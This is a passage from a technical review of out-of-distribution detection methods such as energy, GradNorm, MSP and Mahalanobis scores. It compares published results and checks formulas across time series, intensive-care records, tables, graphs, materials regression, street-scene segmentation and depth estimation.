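Gungor and colleagues conclude that most of the imported methods, including MSP, energy, ReAct and DICE, are unreliable on time series. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and DICE removes less important weights from the last layer. Both normally compute the energy afterwards, so three of these four unreliable methods are forms of the energy score.

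Deep feature modelling did best on all three architectures. One version finds the main directions in which each known class's features vary, projects a new input's features onto them, and marks the input as OOD if its features are far from their projection. Like the Mahalanobis score, this method needs the features but not the logits.

Gungor and colleagues also tried contrastive training, which teaches a network to give altered copies of the same recording similar features. It raised average AUROC by 4.3% over ordinary cross-entropy training. ReAct and DICE improved the most, while MSP and ODIN barely changed. Even with the best of seven ways of altering the recordings, the AUROC averaged over detection methods was only 0.634 on the datasets they selected for this test.

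Weak classifiers may explain part of this. With ordinary training, average accuracy on the known classes was only 73.7%. Ten of the 13 datasets have fewer than 300 training recordings before the split. The handwriting dataset has 150 recordings in 26 classes, or about six per class.

The correlation between AUROC and classifier accuracy was 0.71 for energy, 0.49 for MSP and 0.89 for deep feature modelling. These figures show how closely detection follows the quality of the classifier, not how good the detection is, though Gungor and colleagues take the strong correlations as a sign that distance and density methods suit time series better. Energy's correlation gives some reason to expect that it would improve with more training data.

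Four of the datasets have only four classes, so their classifiers choose between two. As with the reviews, energy can hardly improve on MSP for a two-class classifier unless the average logit varies between inputs.

### The GradNorm result in TS-OOD

Gungor and colleagues describe GradNorm as a gradient with respect to the input and treat a large gradient as a sign of OOD data. But Huang and colleagues, who published GradNorm, take the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights and treat a large gradient as a sign of familiar data.

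If the experiment used the right gradient and only reversed the score's direction, subtracting the AUROC from 1 would give the correct value. If it used the input gradient, the AUROC is for a different score, and the correct value can't be recovered from it.

The paper links to no code, so readers can't tell which score the experiment ran. It also describes ReAct loosely, treating weak activations as the sign of OOD data, although ReAct works by capping strong ones. The code may therefore be correct even if the paper's descriptions are careless. Until someone repeats the experiment, TS-OOD is poor evidence about how well or badly GradNorm works on time series. This problem doesn't affect the findings about energy, MSP and feature models, which don't depend on GradNorm.

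### OOD recordings from other datasets

In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) object to splitting a dataset by class because this assumes that the sensors and recording conditions stay the same. In practice, new kinds of signal often come with new hardware, a different population or new preprocessing. Lunardi et al. therefore took OOD recordings from other datasets, using all of two large public archives.

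These are their AUROCs for MSP and the Mahalanobis score on recordings with a single channel:

| OOD recordings | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 0.545 | 0.919 |
| Far-OOD, human activity | 0.557 | 0.970 |
| Far-OOD, audio | 0.434 | 0.747 |
| Far-OOD, motion | 0.422 | 0.849 |
| Far-OOD, heart signals | 0.700 | 0.970 |
| Far-OOD, spectra | 0.388 | 0.996 |
| Far-OOD, other | 0.499 | 0.958 |

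The two rows of results have the same classification score (an F1 of 79.0), so they presumably use the same classifier. Its features separate most of the OOD recordings very well, but its highest predicted probability does worse than guessing on four of the six far-OOD groups. The comparison leaves out Energy and GradNorm, and Gungor and colleagues would consider the test too easy, but the results still support the main finding of TS-OOD that the features hold much more of the useful information than the outputs.

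Lunardi and colleagues' own method, HyperTF, processes each recording as both a sequence and a set of frequencies and trains the two sets of features to point in the same direction. Near-OOD AUROC rose only from 0.919 to 0.939, but on audio it rose from 0.747 to 0.946. Frequencies carry much of the information in sound, so it makes sense that a network with direct access to them would improve most on audio.

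### What the scores become with two classes

Many medical predictions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient will survive. With two classes, the formulas for the scores are simple enough that we can predict much of how the scores will behave.

If $p$ is the probability of one class, GradNorm's output factor is $|2p-1|$, which ranks inputs exactly as MSP does, as the section on ablations explained. At $T=1$, GradNorm is therefore

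$$\text{GradNorm}(x) = \lVert\phi(x)\rVert_1\,|2p(x)-1|.$$

If $d$ is the gap between the two logits, $|2p-1|$ equals $\tanh(|d|/2)$, which levels off quickly:

| Gap between logits | MSP | $\lvert 2p-1\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |

Increasing the gap from 4 to 8 raises the factor by less than 4%, so an input with a gap of 4 will look more familiar than one with a gap of 8 if its features are 5% larger.

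Energy has a different problem. Many two-class models have only one output, $f$, and compute the probability of the positive class as $1/(1+e^{-f})$. This is the same as a softmax over two logits, $f$ and 0, so the energy is

$$E(x) = -\log\left(1+e^{f(x)}\right).$$

Under this formula, a confident positive has a large $f$ and a very low energy, while a confident negative has an energy just below zero, the formula's upper limit. Subtracting $f/2$ from both logits removes this asymmetry. The average logit becomes zero, and the energy depends only on the gap between the logits, as with the review classifiers.

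For a model that predicts death in hospital, the two versions give:

| Output $f$ | Predicted risk of death | Energy, logits $f$ and 0 | Energy, logits $f/2$ and $-f/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | −5.007 | −2.507 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| −5 | 0.7% | −0.007 | −2.507 |

With logits $f$ and 0, energy ranks patients by predicted risk of death, so the patient judged most likely to survive looks the most unfamiliar. In a hospital where most patients survive, the score would flag the most ordinary cases first. With symmetric logits, energy ranks patients exactly as MSP does. The two versions differ by the kind of shift $c(x)$ that leaves the training loss unchanged, and here a programmer introduces it by choosing how to write the output.

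GradNorm doesn't have this problem. With a single output, the gradient of its divergence is $(p-\tfrac12)\phi$, so its score is half the two-logit score and ranks inputs in the same order. Code that applies softmax directly to one output would fail differently, giving every input an MSP of 1 and a GradNorm of 0.

### Intensive-care records

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, compared 17 post-hoc scores, including energy and GradNorm, on tables of medical records. They used two public databases of intensive-care patients, eICU (54,826 patients after filtering) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). The models predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood glucose. About 7% of the eICU patients and 13% of the MIMIC-IV patients died.

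They trained three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain stack of fully connected layers, a ResNet adapted to tables, and a transformer. For the far-OOD test, they trained on one database and used the other as OOD data. These are AUROCs averaged over five runs:

| Training data, network | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, MLP | 0.512 | 0.514 | 0.502 | 0.843 |
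| eICU, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.481 | 0.969 |
| eICU, transformer | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.695 | 0.841 |
| MIMIC-IV, MLP | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.127 | 0.989 |
| MIMIC-IV, ResNet | 0.195 | 0.385 | 0.075 | 0.997 |
| MIMIC-IV, transformer | 0.661 | 0.644 | 0.664 | 0.942 |

Energy is within two points of MSP in five of the six rows, as expected from the algebra for two logits with a steady average. The exception is the ResNet on MIMIC-IV, where energy is 19 points better but has a standard deviation of 27 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The close agreement elsewhere suggests that the benchmark didn't use the lopsided single-output version of energy, which would often have ranked patients in nearly the opposite order to MSP.

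GradNorm almost matches MSP on the MLP, so the feature norm must have had little separate effect there. On the ResNet, GradNorm is 12 to 16 points worse than MSP, and this loss must again come from the feature norm.

The AUROC of 0.134 means that the MLP was usually more confident about a patient from the other database than about one from the database it was trained on. A hospital couldn't know in advance to reverse the score, because MSP was at chance with an MLP on eICU and above chance with a transformer. Energy has the same problem on language models.

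The Mahalanobis score reached at least 0.84 in every row. Methods that model the table directly and ignore the classifier also did well. Probabilistic principal component analysis, a simple method that finds the main directions of variation in the data, reached 0.967 on eICU and 0.998 on MIMIC-IV. Energy and GradNorm didn't solve far-OOD detection on these tables, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues call it almost solved because of the results from the other methods.

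### Why extreme values look familiar

An artificial test shows one way these scores can fail. Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied a single feature of each known patient by 10, 100 or 1,000, treated the result as OOD, and averaged over 100 choices of feature. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà introduced the idea in *Trust Issues* (2020), where they also found uncertainty scores unreliable at detecting OOD patients in medical tables.

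A larger multiplier should make detection easier, since a heart rate of 80,000 is more obviously wrong than one of 800. These AUROCs are for models trained on eICU:

| Feature multiplied by | Energy, ResNet | GradNorm, ResNet | Mahalanobis, ResNet | Energy, transformer | GradNorm, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.401 | 0.744 | 0.509 | 0.520 |
| 100 | 0.345 | 0.204 | 0.889 | 0.555 | 0.595 |
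| 1,000 | 0.185 | 0.097 | 0.913 | 0.702 | 0.736 |

With the ResNet, energy and GradNorm get worse as the corruption becomes more extreme. Many simple networks are piecewise linear, so once an input is far enough from the training data, the logits keep growing in proportion to the distance. The gaps between the logits widen, which pushes MSP towards 1 and lowers the energy. The features grow as well, so both of GradNorm's factors increase, which may be why GradNorm does even worse than energy.

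In a small example with two-dimensional inputs, Azizmalayeri and colleagues show that an MLP and a ResNet become more confident with distance from the training data, while a transformer becomes more confident in some directions and less confident in others. They attribute the transformer's behaviour to its attention mechanism, which relates the input features to each other. Another possible cause is that this type of transformer, like the Vision Transformer, normalises the features before the last layer, which keeps them from growing without limit.

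### Patients from another group

For the near-OOD tests, Azizmalayeri and colleagues divided one database by age, sex, ethnicity, type of admission or first care unit. For example, they trained one model only on patients over 70 and used younger patients as the OOD inputs. Most results were close to chance. When they split the eICU database by age, all 24 methods had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.52 on every network.

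It isn't clear that a good detector should do better. A patient of 65 can have the same vital signs as one of 75, and both will still either survive or die. If the model predicts survival equally well for both age groups, flagging the younger patient is a false alarm. The benchmark reports mortality predictions only on the training population, so it doesn't show which groups needed a warning.

Energy did well in one of these tests, but plain MSP did about as well. With a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV patients who first entered the cardiac unit, energy detected patients from other units with an AUROC of 0.778. Mahalanobis also reached 0.778, MSP reached 0.776, and the best method reached 0.797. GradNorm reached only 0.625.

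### Tables with more classes and a pretrained model

The medical tests don't show whether energy does better on tables with more classes or with a large pretrained model. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested both together in *CCD*, using TabPFN v2, a pretrained transformer that reads a labelled table as context and predicts new rows without further training. Their 14 tables have at least three classes each, and they held out one class from each table as OOD.

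They also varied whether the known-class rows came from familiar entities, such as people or courses that already appear in the context. In practice, a fraud detector has to judge new merchants and a medical model has to judge new patients. The AUROCs below use the same OOD rows in both columns:

| Score | Known classes, familiar and new entities mixed by a random split | Known classes, new entities only |
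|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.676 | 0.566 |
| Energy | 0.677 | 0.580 |
| Nearest neighbour on the raw columns | 0.786 | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis on the model's features | 0.856 | 0.736 |
| CCD | 0.865 | 0.818 |

Energy beats MSP by 1.4 points on new entities and by almost nothing on the random split. A nearest-neighbour search that doesn't use the pretrained model beats energy by 11 to 16 points. None of the 17 detectors in the comparison uses gradients.

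The scores on new entities are low partly because confidence drops for new people as well as for new classes. On a table of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures by people in the context, 0.51 for known gestures by new people, and 0.76 for the unknown gesture. Known gestures by new people therefore tend to rank as more unfamiliar than the unknown gesture. On four of the 14 tables, MSP had an AUROC below 0.24.

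CCD, the method that Wu, Hao and colleagues propose, uses the context to measure this effect:

1. Remove a group of entities from the context, score their rows using the remaining entities, and repeat until every group has been left out once.
2. Use these scores as a reference for how known classes look when the entity is new.
3. Compare a test row's confidence, and three measures of its distance from the context, with this reference.
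4. Combine the four results, giving less weight to distances that change most for new entities and to confidence if it was rarely high in step 1.

CCD had the highest average AUROC, though energy beat it on three tables. Removing confidence from CCD lowered its AUROC by 3.3 points, so the model's outputs help beyond what the distances provide. CCD improves on energy because it uses information about which rows belong to the same entity, and the energy formula does not.

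### Averaging energy over a graph

A graph offers more structure of this kind. It consists of nodes joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations, and a graph neural network classifies each node using its own features and those of nearby nodes. (Graph networks that predict the properties of a material are a regression case.)

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced GNNSafe, which computes the usual energy for every node and then repeatedly mixes it with the average energy of the node's neighbours:

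$$E_i^{(k)} = \alpha E_i^{(k-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}E_j^{(k-1)}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of nodes linked to node $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of its own energy the node keeps. The standard version uses $\alpha=0.5$ and two rounds. The method does not change the classifier or its predictions.

Suppose a known paper has an energy of −5 and an unknown one has −6, so the unknown paper looks more familiar. The known paper's neighbours have energies of −9 and −11, and the unknown paper's neighbours both have −2. After one round of averaging with the neighbours, the known paper has 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−10), or −7.5, and the unknown paper has −4, so the unknown paper now correctly looks less familiar.

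This works if linked nodes tend to come from the same source. The energy of a single OOD node surrounded by familiar ones would move in the wrong direction. Too many rounds also make all the energies alike. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that detection first improved and then got worse as they increased the number of rounds to 64.

They tested GNNSafe on five datasets. In Twitch, the nodes are users of a streaming site, and the OOD nodes come from separate networks of users. In the dated papers, the classifier trained on work from before 2015 and the OOD nodes are papers from after 2017. Cora is a smaller citation network with three kinds of OOD data: a randomly generated set of links, artificially blended node features, and classes left out of training. These are the AUROCs:

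| Test | MSP | Energy | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | 0.336 | 0.512 | 0.668 |
| Dated papers | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.711 |
| Cora, random links | 0.709 | 0.717 | 0.875 |
| Cora, blended features | 0.854 | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Cora, new classes | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.928 |

GNNSafe improved on plain energy in all of these tests. It also did so in six tests on the other two datasets, by 0.7 to 3.5 points. In two of those six, its results match those of energy fine-tuning to the second decimal, which may be a copying error in one of the rows.

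On Cora, the gain was 16 points with random links but only one point with new classes. The random links form a separate OOD graph, so all the neighbours of an OOD node are also OOD, which is the best case for averaging. Nodes from new classes are in the same graph as nodes from known classes and can link to them. The large gains on separate graphs are therefore weaker evidence of how well averaging helps to find a few unfamiliar nodes in a familiar network.

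The links clearly help even without a graph network. Averaging an MLP's energies over the graph gave results competitive with those from graph networks, although the MLP itself ignores links. Plain energy beat MSP by only about a point or less on Cora and the dated papers. Its lead was larger on Twitch, but the two scores came from classifiers with different accuracies (70.4% for energy and 68.7% for MSP), so part of that lead may come from training.

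Averaging also combines well with energy fine-tuning. On Twitch, with another network of users as the auxiliary outliers, fine-tuned energy without averaging reached an AUROC of 0.845 and an FPR95 of 61%. Fine-tuning the averaged energies raised AUROC to 0.954 and lowered FPR95 to 34%. The outliers came from the same site as the test networks, so they were probably unusually good examples of the inputs the detector had to flag.

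ODIN is the only gradient-based score in these tests. Its AUROC was almost exactly 0.5 on all three versions of Cora, while the largest predicted probability, which ODIN builds on, had an AUROC of at least 0.709. ODIN's settings or code may have given most inputs the same score, so this result is weak evidence against using gradient-based scores on graphs.

### Limiting extreme energies

Averaging lets one extreme value affect a whole neighbourhood. Suppose an OOD node has an energy of −2 and four neighbours, three with −2 and one with −30. The neighbours average −9, so one round of averaging moves the node to −5.5 and makes it look much more familiar. If the extreme neighbour had −10 instead, the node would move only to −3.

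NodeSafe, introduced by Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, trains the classifier to produce fewer extreme energy scores. It adds two penalties to the loss, one that keeps the length of the logit vector similar for all nodes and one that keeps the sum of the logits similar. Because the sum is the average logit times the number of classes, the second penalty acts on the part of the energy that cross-entropy does not constrain. Neither penalty needs auxiliary outliers.

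Yang and colleagues support the length penalty by stating that if all logit vectors have length $M$ and there are $C$ classes, the negative energy is at most $\log C + M/\sqrt C$. This limit is too low. With seven classes and $M=10$, the formula gives about 5.7, but a node with one logit of 10 and six logits of 0 has a negative energy of just over 10. A correct limit is $M+\log C$. Fixing the length therefore still bounds the energy, as the method requires, but less tightly than they claim.

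The effect on FPR95 was often large:

| Test | Energy | GNNSafe | NodeSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | 91.6% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Dated papers | 90.8% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| Cora, random links | 88.7% | 73.2% | 25.6% |
| Cora, blended features | 65.8% | 38.9% | 23.1% |
| Cora, new classes | 41.1% | 30.8% | 29.4% |
| Citeseer, random links | 87.6% | 74.7% | 57.9% |
| Citeseer, new classes | 38.8% | 36.5% | 29.3% |

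Citeseer is another citation network. NodeSafe did best in every row, and its results and GNNSafe's are good evidence that adapting energy to the structure of the data can help. But the energy and GNNSafe results for Twitch, the dated papers and Cora match the earlier paper's, so Yang and colleagues probably copied them and their table doesn't independently confirm GNNSafe's gains. Improvement was again smallest on two of the more realistic tests, new classes in Cora and papers from later years. NodeSafe still accepted 84% of the later papers.

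Results with one penalty removed show where the gain comes from:

| AUROC | GNNSafe, no penalty | Sum penalty only | Length penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, average of three tests | 0.913 | 0.693 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Twitch | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| Dated papers | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.719 | 0.724 |

The length penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Making the sum of the logits uniform helped only when combined with the length penalty, and on its own it made detection worse than using no penalty. Yang and colleagues suspect that the sum is hard to control when the logits can grow without limit.

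Unlike GNNSafe, NodeSafe changes the classifier, whose accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.8% on Twitch and fell from 53.4% to 51.2% on the dated papers. Adding the penalties at the start of training, rather than after the classifier had learned to separate the classes, harmed its accuracy and didn't improve detection.

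## Tests on regression and image segmentation

GNNSafe and NodeSafe work on classifiers, so every node has logits from which to compute an energy. A regression model predicts a quantity, such as the stiffness of a crystal, and usually outputs a single number $f(x)$. If we treat that number as the only logit, the energy becomes

$$E(x) = -T\log e^{f(x)/T} = -f(x),$$

so the crystal with the lowest predicted stiffness would look the most unfamiliar. GradNorm fails in a different way. Huang and colleagues differentiate the divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution. With one output, both are always 1, so the gradient is zero for every input.

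A gradient score for regression therefore needs something else to differentiate. Differentiating the output with respect to the last layer's weights gives only the features. Differentiating the squared error $(f(x)-t)^2$ gives $2(f(x)-t)\,\phi(x)$, but this requires a target $t$, and the true value is unknown when the model is in use. The model's own prediction can't be the target, because the gradient would again be zero. Some methods for depth estimation instead use a second prediction, made from an altered image, as the target.

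### Fifteen detectors on materials

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested whether post-hoc detectors that work on image classifiers also work on regression models for materials. The models are graph networks, which represent a crystal as atoms linked to nearby atoms. They predict refractive index, shear modulus (resistance to a change of shape), bulk modulus (resistance to compression), formation energy and vibration frequency. Yu and colleagues trained four network designs with three random seeds each.

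Yu and colleagues divided each dataset by 15 rules. Six rules concern composition, such as whether a material contains oxygen, and nine concern structure, such as whether the crystal is cubic. For each rule, the larger group supplied the ID data and the smaller group the OOD data. This gave 300 combinations of property, network and rule, of which 264 remained after they dropped groups with fewer than 50 materials.

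All 15 detectors performed close to chance. The table shows eight of them, including the best:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Settings with AUROC above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the closest training example | 0.531 | 13.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.526 | 13.1% |
| Nearest neighbours after ASH | 0.516 | 11.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.512 | 10.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.513 | 8.5% |
| Mahalanobis after ReAct | 0.512 | 8.0% |
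| ViM without its logit term | 0.509 | 8.5% |
| Feature norm | 0.500 | 6.1% |

MOOD tests neither the energy score nor GradNorm, but it does test ASH and ReAct, two other methods from image work. Both normally feed into an energy score, so Yu and colleagues had to combine them with distances instead. The two methods made almost no difference on these networks.

The feature norm is the closest thing in MOOD to a gradient score. Yu and colleagues treat inputs with small norms as familiar, whereas GradNorm is based on the assumption that familiar inputs have large norms. Reversing the feature-norm score would not change its average of 0.500.

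The poor averages also reflect the choice of shifts. Highly symmetric crystals, for example, tend to lie near the centre of the training data, so they aren't very unfamiliar even when held out. The networks had a larger average error on the OOD materials in only 153 of the 264 settings. In the other 111, accepting the OOD materials would not have made the predictions worse on average.

### Signal that detectors miss and signal that features lack

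A detector can fail because it uses the features badly or because they lack the necessary information. To tell these cases apart, Yu and colleagues trained supervised probes, small classifiers that learn from labelled examples to separate ID from OOD features. One was linear and the other was a neural network with two hidden layers. They tested each probe on materials left out of its training. Nobody could deploy such a probe against unknown shifts, but its success shows that the features contain a usable signal.

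A task is called "method-bottlenecked" if the linear probe has an average AUROC of at least 0.55 and beats the detectors by at least 0.05. If the probe falls below 0.55, the task is "encoder-bottlenecked", meaning the features lack a signal the probe can find. A task is "mixed" if the probe reaches 0.55 but its lead over the detectors is smaller than 0.05.

| Property | Linear probe | Average detector | Best detector | Label against average | Label against best |
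|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method | Mixed |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method | Mixed |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder | Encoder |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder | Encoder |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder | Encoder |

The main results compare the probe with the average of all 15 detectors, some of which are very weak. Against cosine similarity, the best detector, the probe's lead shrinks to 0.03 for refractive index and 0.04 for shear modulus, and both labels change to "mixed". Over all 264 settings, cosine similarity recovers 72% of the linear probe's advantage over chance. Detectors could still improve somewhat, but by less than the "method" label suggests.

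The signal is also concentrated in a minority of settings. Yu and colleagues shuffled the ID and OOD labels 100 times to measure how well a probe would do by chance. The real probe clearly beat the shuffled ones in 16 of the 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of the 60 for shear modulus. In some of these settings, its AUROC was close to 1. Most of the highest values came from separating oxides or halides (compounds with elements such as chlorine) from other materials.

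Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to physics. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so a network must keep this information to predict it. Bulk modulus depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it well while discarding the details that separate the groups.

However, the two stiffness tasks gave surprisingly different results, even though both datasets have 10,987 materials and use the same 15 rules. For ALIGNN, one of the four networks, the average error in shear modulus rose from 0.074 on ID materials to 0.098 on OOD ones, but the error in bulk modulus was 0.060 on one group and 0.061 on the other. The probes may be at chance because the networks discard the information, but a mistake in matching features to materials could also explain it. Yu and colleagues have published the features, so other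 researchers can check this.

For vibration frequency, a probe may also miss a weak signal because the sample is small. The test groups average 98 materials each, fewer than the 128 and 256 features that two of the networks produce, which makes a subtle difference hard to learn.

### Detection and the rise in prediction error

The detectors did better when the shift harmed the predictions more. Yu and colleagues compared each detector's AUROC with the logarithm of the ratio of OOD error to ID error. In the 153 settings where the error rose, the AUROC for cosine similarity was about 0.18 higher with each doubling of the error. The size of the rise explained 45% of the variation in AUROC for cosine similarity but only 1% for the feature norm.

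This relationship has limited practical use. Users can't apply it to predict whether a detector will work, because measuring the rise in error requires the true values for OOD materials. Cosine similarity's average AUROC in those 153 settings was still only 0.549. The relationship also has clear exceptions. When Yu and colleagues held out materials from sparsely populated ranges of refractive index, the average error rose from 0.463 to 0.685, but two distance-based detectors had AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.509.

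The scores were more useful for avoiding large errors than for telling the two groups apart. Yu and colleagues tested eight detectors on selective prediction, withholding predictions for the most unfamiliar materials first. Depending on the detector, this closed 14% to 37% of the gap between withholding predictions at random and an ideal rule that withholds those with the largest errors first. These figures come from a single training seed, and the eight detectors don't include cosine similarity.

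The feature norm did worst, at 14%. Kernel PCA, which measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct a new example, did best, but its AUROC for OOD detection was only 0.512. It probably flags materials that are unusual within either group, and unusual materials tend to be harder to predict.

### A gradient score for each pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, so each pixel has its own logits and both energy and GradNorm are defined. Maag and Riedlinger, in *Pixel-Wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, proposed a score for finding objects that don't belong to any of the network's classes. They start from the cross-entropy loss with a uniform target and differentiate it with respect to the last layer's weights, as GradNorm does. To measure the gradient's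 size, they use an exponent of 0.5. If the last layer looks at one pixel at a time, their formulas give

$$\text{score} = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(\sum_k\sqrt{p_k}\Big)^2\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{|\phi_i|}\Big)^2.$$

However, this isn't the size of the gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, but their formula uses $p_k(1-1/K)$. The difference matters a great deal, as an example with the 19 classes of their street scenes shows:

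| Pixel | Class factor, published formula | Class factor, true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One class has probability 1 | 0.95 | 26 |
| All classes have equal probability | 18 | 0 |

Maag and Riedlinger treat a high score as a sign of an unfamiliar object, which makes sense for the published formula but not for the true gradient. The logarithm of $(\sum_k\sqrt{p_k})^2$ is a form of entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. The score therefore combines an entropy with the size of the features. Since Maag and Riedlinger compute it from these formulas instead of backpropagating, their results support that combination but are weak evidence for the usefulness of gradients themselves.

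Maag and Riedlinger got good results with a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. They submitted its scores to a public benchmark with four sets of images. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the flagged pixels belong to unfamiliar objects and few of those objects are missed. The last column gives results for a network retrained to be uncertain about auxiliary outliers.

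| Test set | MSP | Entropy | Mahalanobis | Pixel-wise gradient score | Retrained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 30.1% | 52.0% | 55.0% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| Fishyscapes | 5.6% | 14.0% | 32.9% | 26.9% | 44.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0% | 31.6% | 20.0% | 42.8% | 85.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7% | 20.6% | 20.9% | 16.5% | 85.1% |

The pixel-wise score beat MSP, Monte Carlo dropout (which averages repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off) and an ensemble of several networks on all four sets, and it beat entropy on three. On LostAndFound, which shows small obstacles on roads, it wrongly flagged 9.8% of ordinary pixels when it caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 30.0% for entropy. On RoadObstacle21, which has more varied obstacles, it was slightly worse than entropy by both measures.

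Computing the score added about 1% to the running time. A version that uses the predicted class as its target was about as good as MSP at finding misclassified pixels in ordinary street scenes, slightly better on one network and slightly worse on the other.

The comparison doesn't include the energy score, although it would have been easy to compute. In *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023) did apply energy fine-tuning to individual pixels. They pasted objects cut from other photographs into street scenes and trained the network to give the pasted pixels a high energy.

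They noticed that a trained network assigns most of these pixels to a few of its classes. Their loss therefore puts more pressure on pixels that resemble those common classes. It measures this with

$$Z = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\pi_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of pasted pixels that the original network assigns to class $k$. If 80% go to one class and 20% to another, a pixel that clearly resembles the first has $Z = 0.8$ and one that resembles the second has $Z = 0.2$. The method raises the target energy and the weight of the penalty in line with $Z$. (The printed loss has the sign of the outlier penalty reversed and would push these energies down.)

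Choi and colleagues put their loss into PEBAL, an existing segmentation method, and report better detection than with the ordinary energy penalty. This supports energy fine-tuning for segmentation, but it doesn't test the post-hoc energy score. Segmentation is also still a form of image classification, done pixel by pixel.

### Gradients for depth estimation

Depth estimation is a genuine regression task. From one photograph, a network predicts the distance to the object at each pixel. Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, supply the missing target in five steps:

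1. Predict the depth $d$ for the image.
2. Flip the image left to right, predict its depth, and flip the result back to get a reference depth $d_r$.
3. Compute the auxiliary loss $(d-d_r)^2$ at each pixel.
4. Differentiate this loss with respect to the features in a late layer of the network.
5. Keep the largest value at each location, enlarge the map to the size of the image, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

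If we hold the reference depth fixed, the gradient for one pixel is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}(d-d_r)^2 = 2(d-d_r)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is a feature. It is the disagreement between the two predictions multiplied by how strongly the depth responds to that feature. If two pixels both have a disagreement of 1 metre, but the depth of the second responds four times as strongly, the second gets a gradient four times as large.

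Hornauer and Belagiannis tested whether the score identifies the pixels with the largest errors. They removed the most uncertain pixels first and compared the remaining error with what remains when pixels are removed in the ideal order. The table gives the area between the two error curves, for relative error and for error in metres; lower is better. "Flipping alone" uses the disagreement without a gradient. KITTI contains street scenes and NYU indoor scenes.

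| Data and type of training | Flipping alone, relative | Gradient, relative | Flipping alone, metres | Gradient, metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, video from one camera | 0.044 | 0.029 | 2.864 | 0.540 |
| KITTI, pairs of cameras | 0.036 | 0.022 | 2.523 | 0.510 |
| NYU, measured depths | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.267 | 0.252 |

The gains on KITTI are large, and flipping alone is a much better control than most gradient studies include. The gain on NYU is small, and for errors in metres, the variation between predictions on several altered images did better than the gradient, at 0.221.

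A later paper, *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis, 2025), gives reason to doubt that the disagreement itself causes the gain. It replaces the flipped image with other altered images. For the KITTI network trained on video, the area for errors in metres was 0.533 with flipping, 0.531 with a greyscale image and 0.591 with added noise. Rotating the image gave 0.68 to 0.74, still far below the 2.867 for flipping alone.

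Since such different references give similar results, the sensitivity term may account for most of the gain. That term may be largest for distant objects, where errors in metres also tend to be largest. Ranking pixels by predicted distance alone would test this. Part of the gain could also come from smoothing, because the gradient map is coarser than the image. Blurring the disagreement map would test that.

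The 2025 study also found large gains over flipping alone on KITTI with MonoViT, a transformer, so the method isn't limited to convolutional networks. But when MonoViT was trained on pairs of cameras, the variance that the network learned to predict did better on relative errors, with 0.022 compared with 0.033 for the gradient score (lower is better). The gradient score also used that variance, as an extra term in the auxiliary loss. Using gradients from several layers instead of one improved the gradient score to 0.026, still worse than the learned variance.

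On NYU, replacing the reference depth with the true depth reduced the area for relative errors from 0.062 to 0.020, so the quality of the reference limits the method there. The gradient score took 18.8 milliseconds per image on the smaller KITTI network, compared with 5.9 for the depth prediction alone.

### Unfamiliar scenes and depth bins

Both studies test error detection on familiar kinds of images, not OOD detection. The method is also awkward to use for whole images because its last step rescales each map separately, so the most uncertain pixel gets a score of 1 in every image, however familiar the scene.

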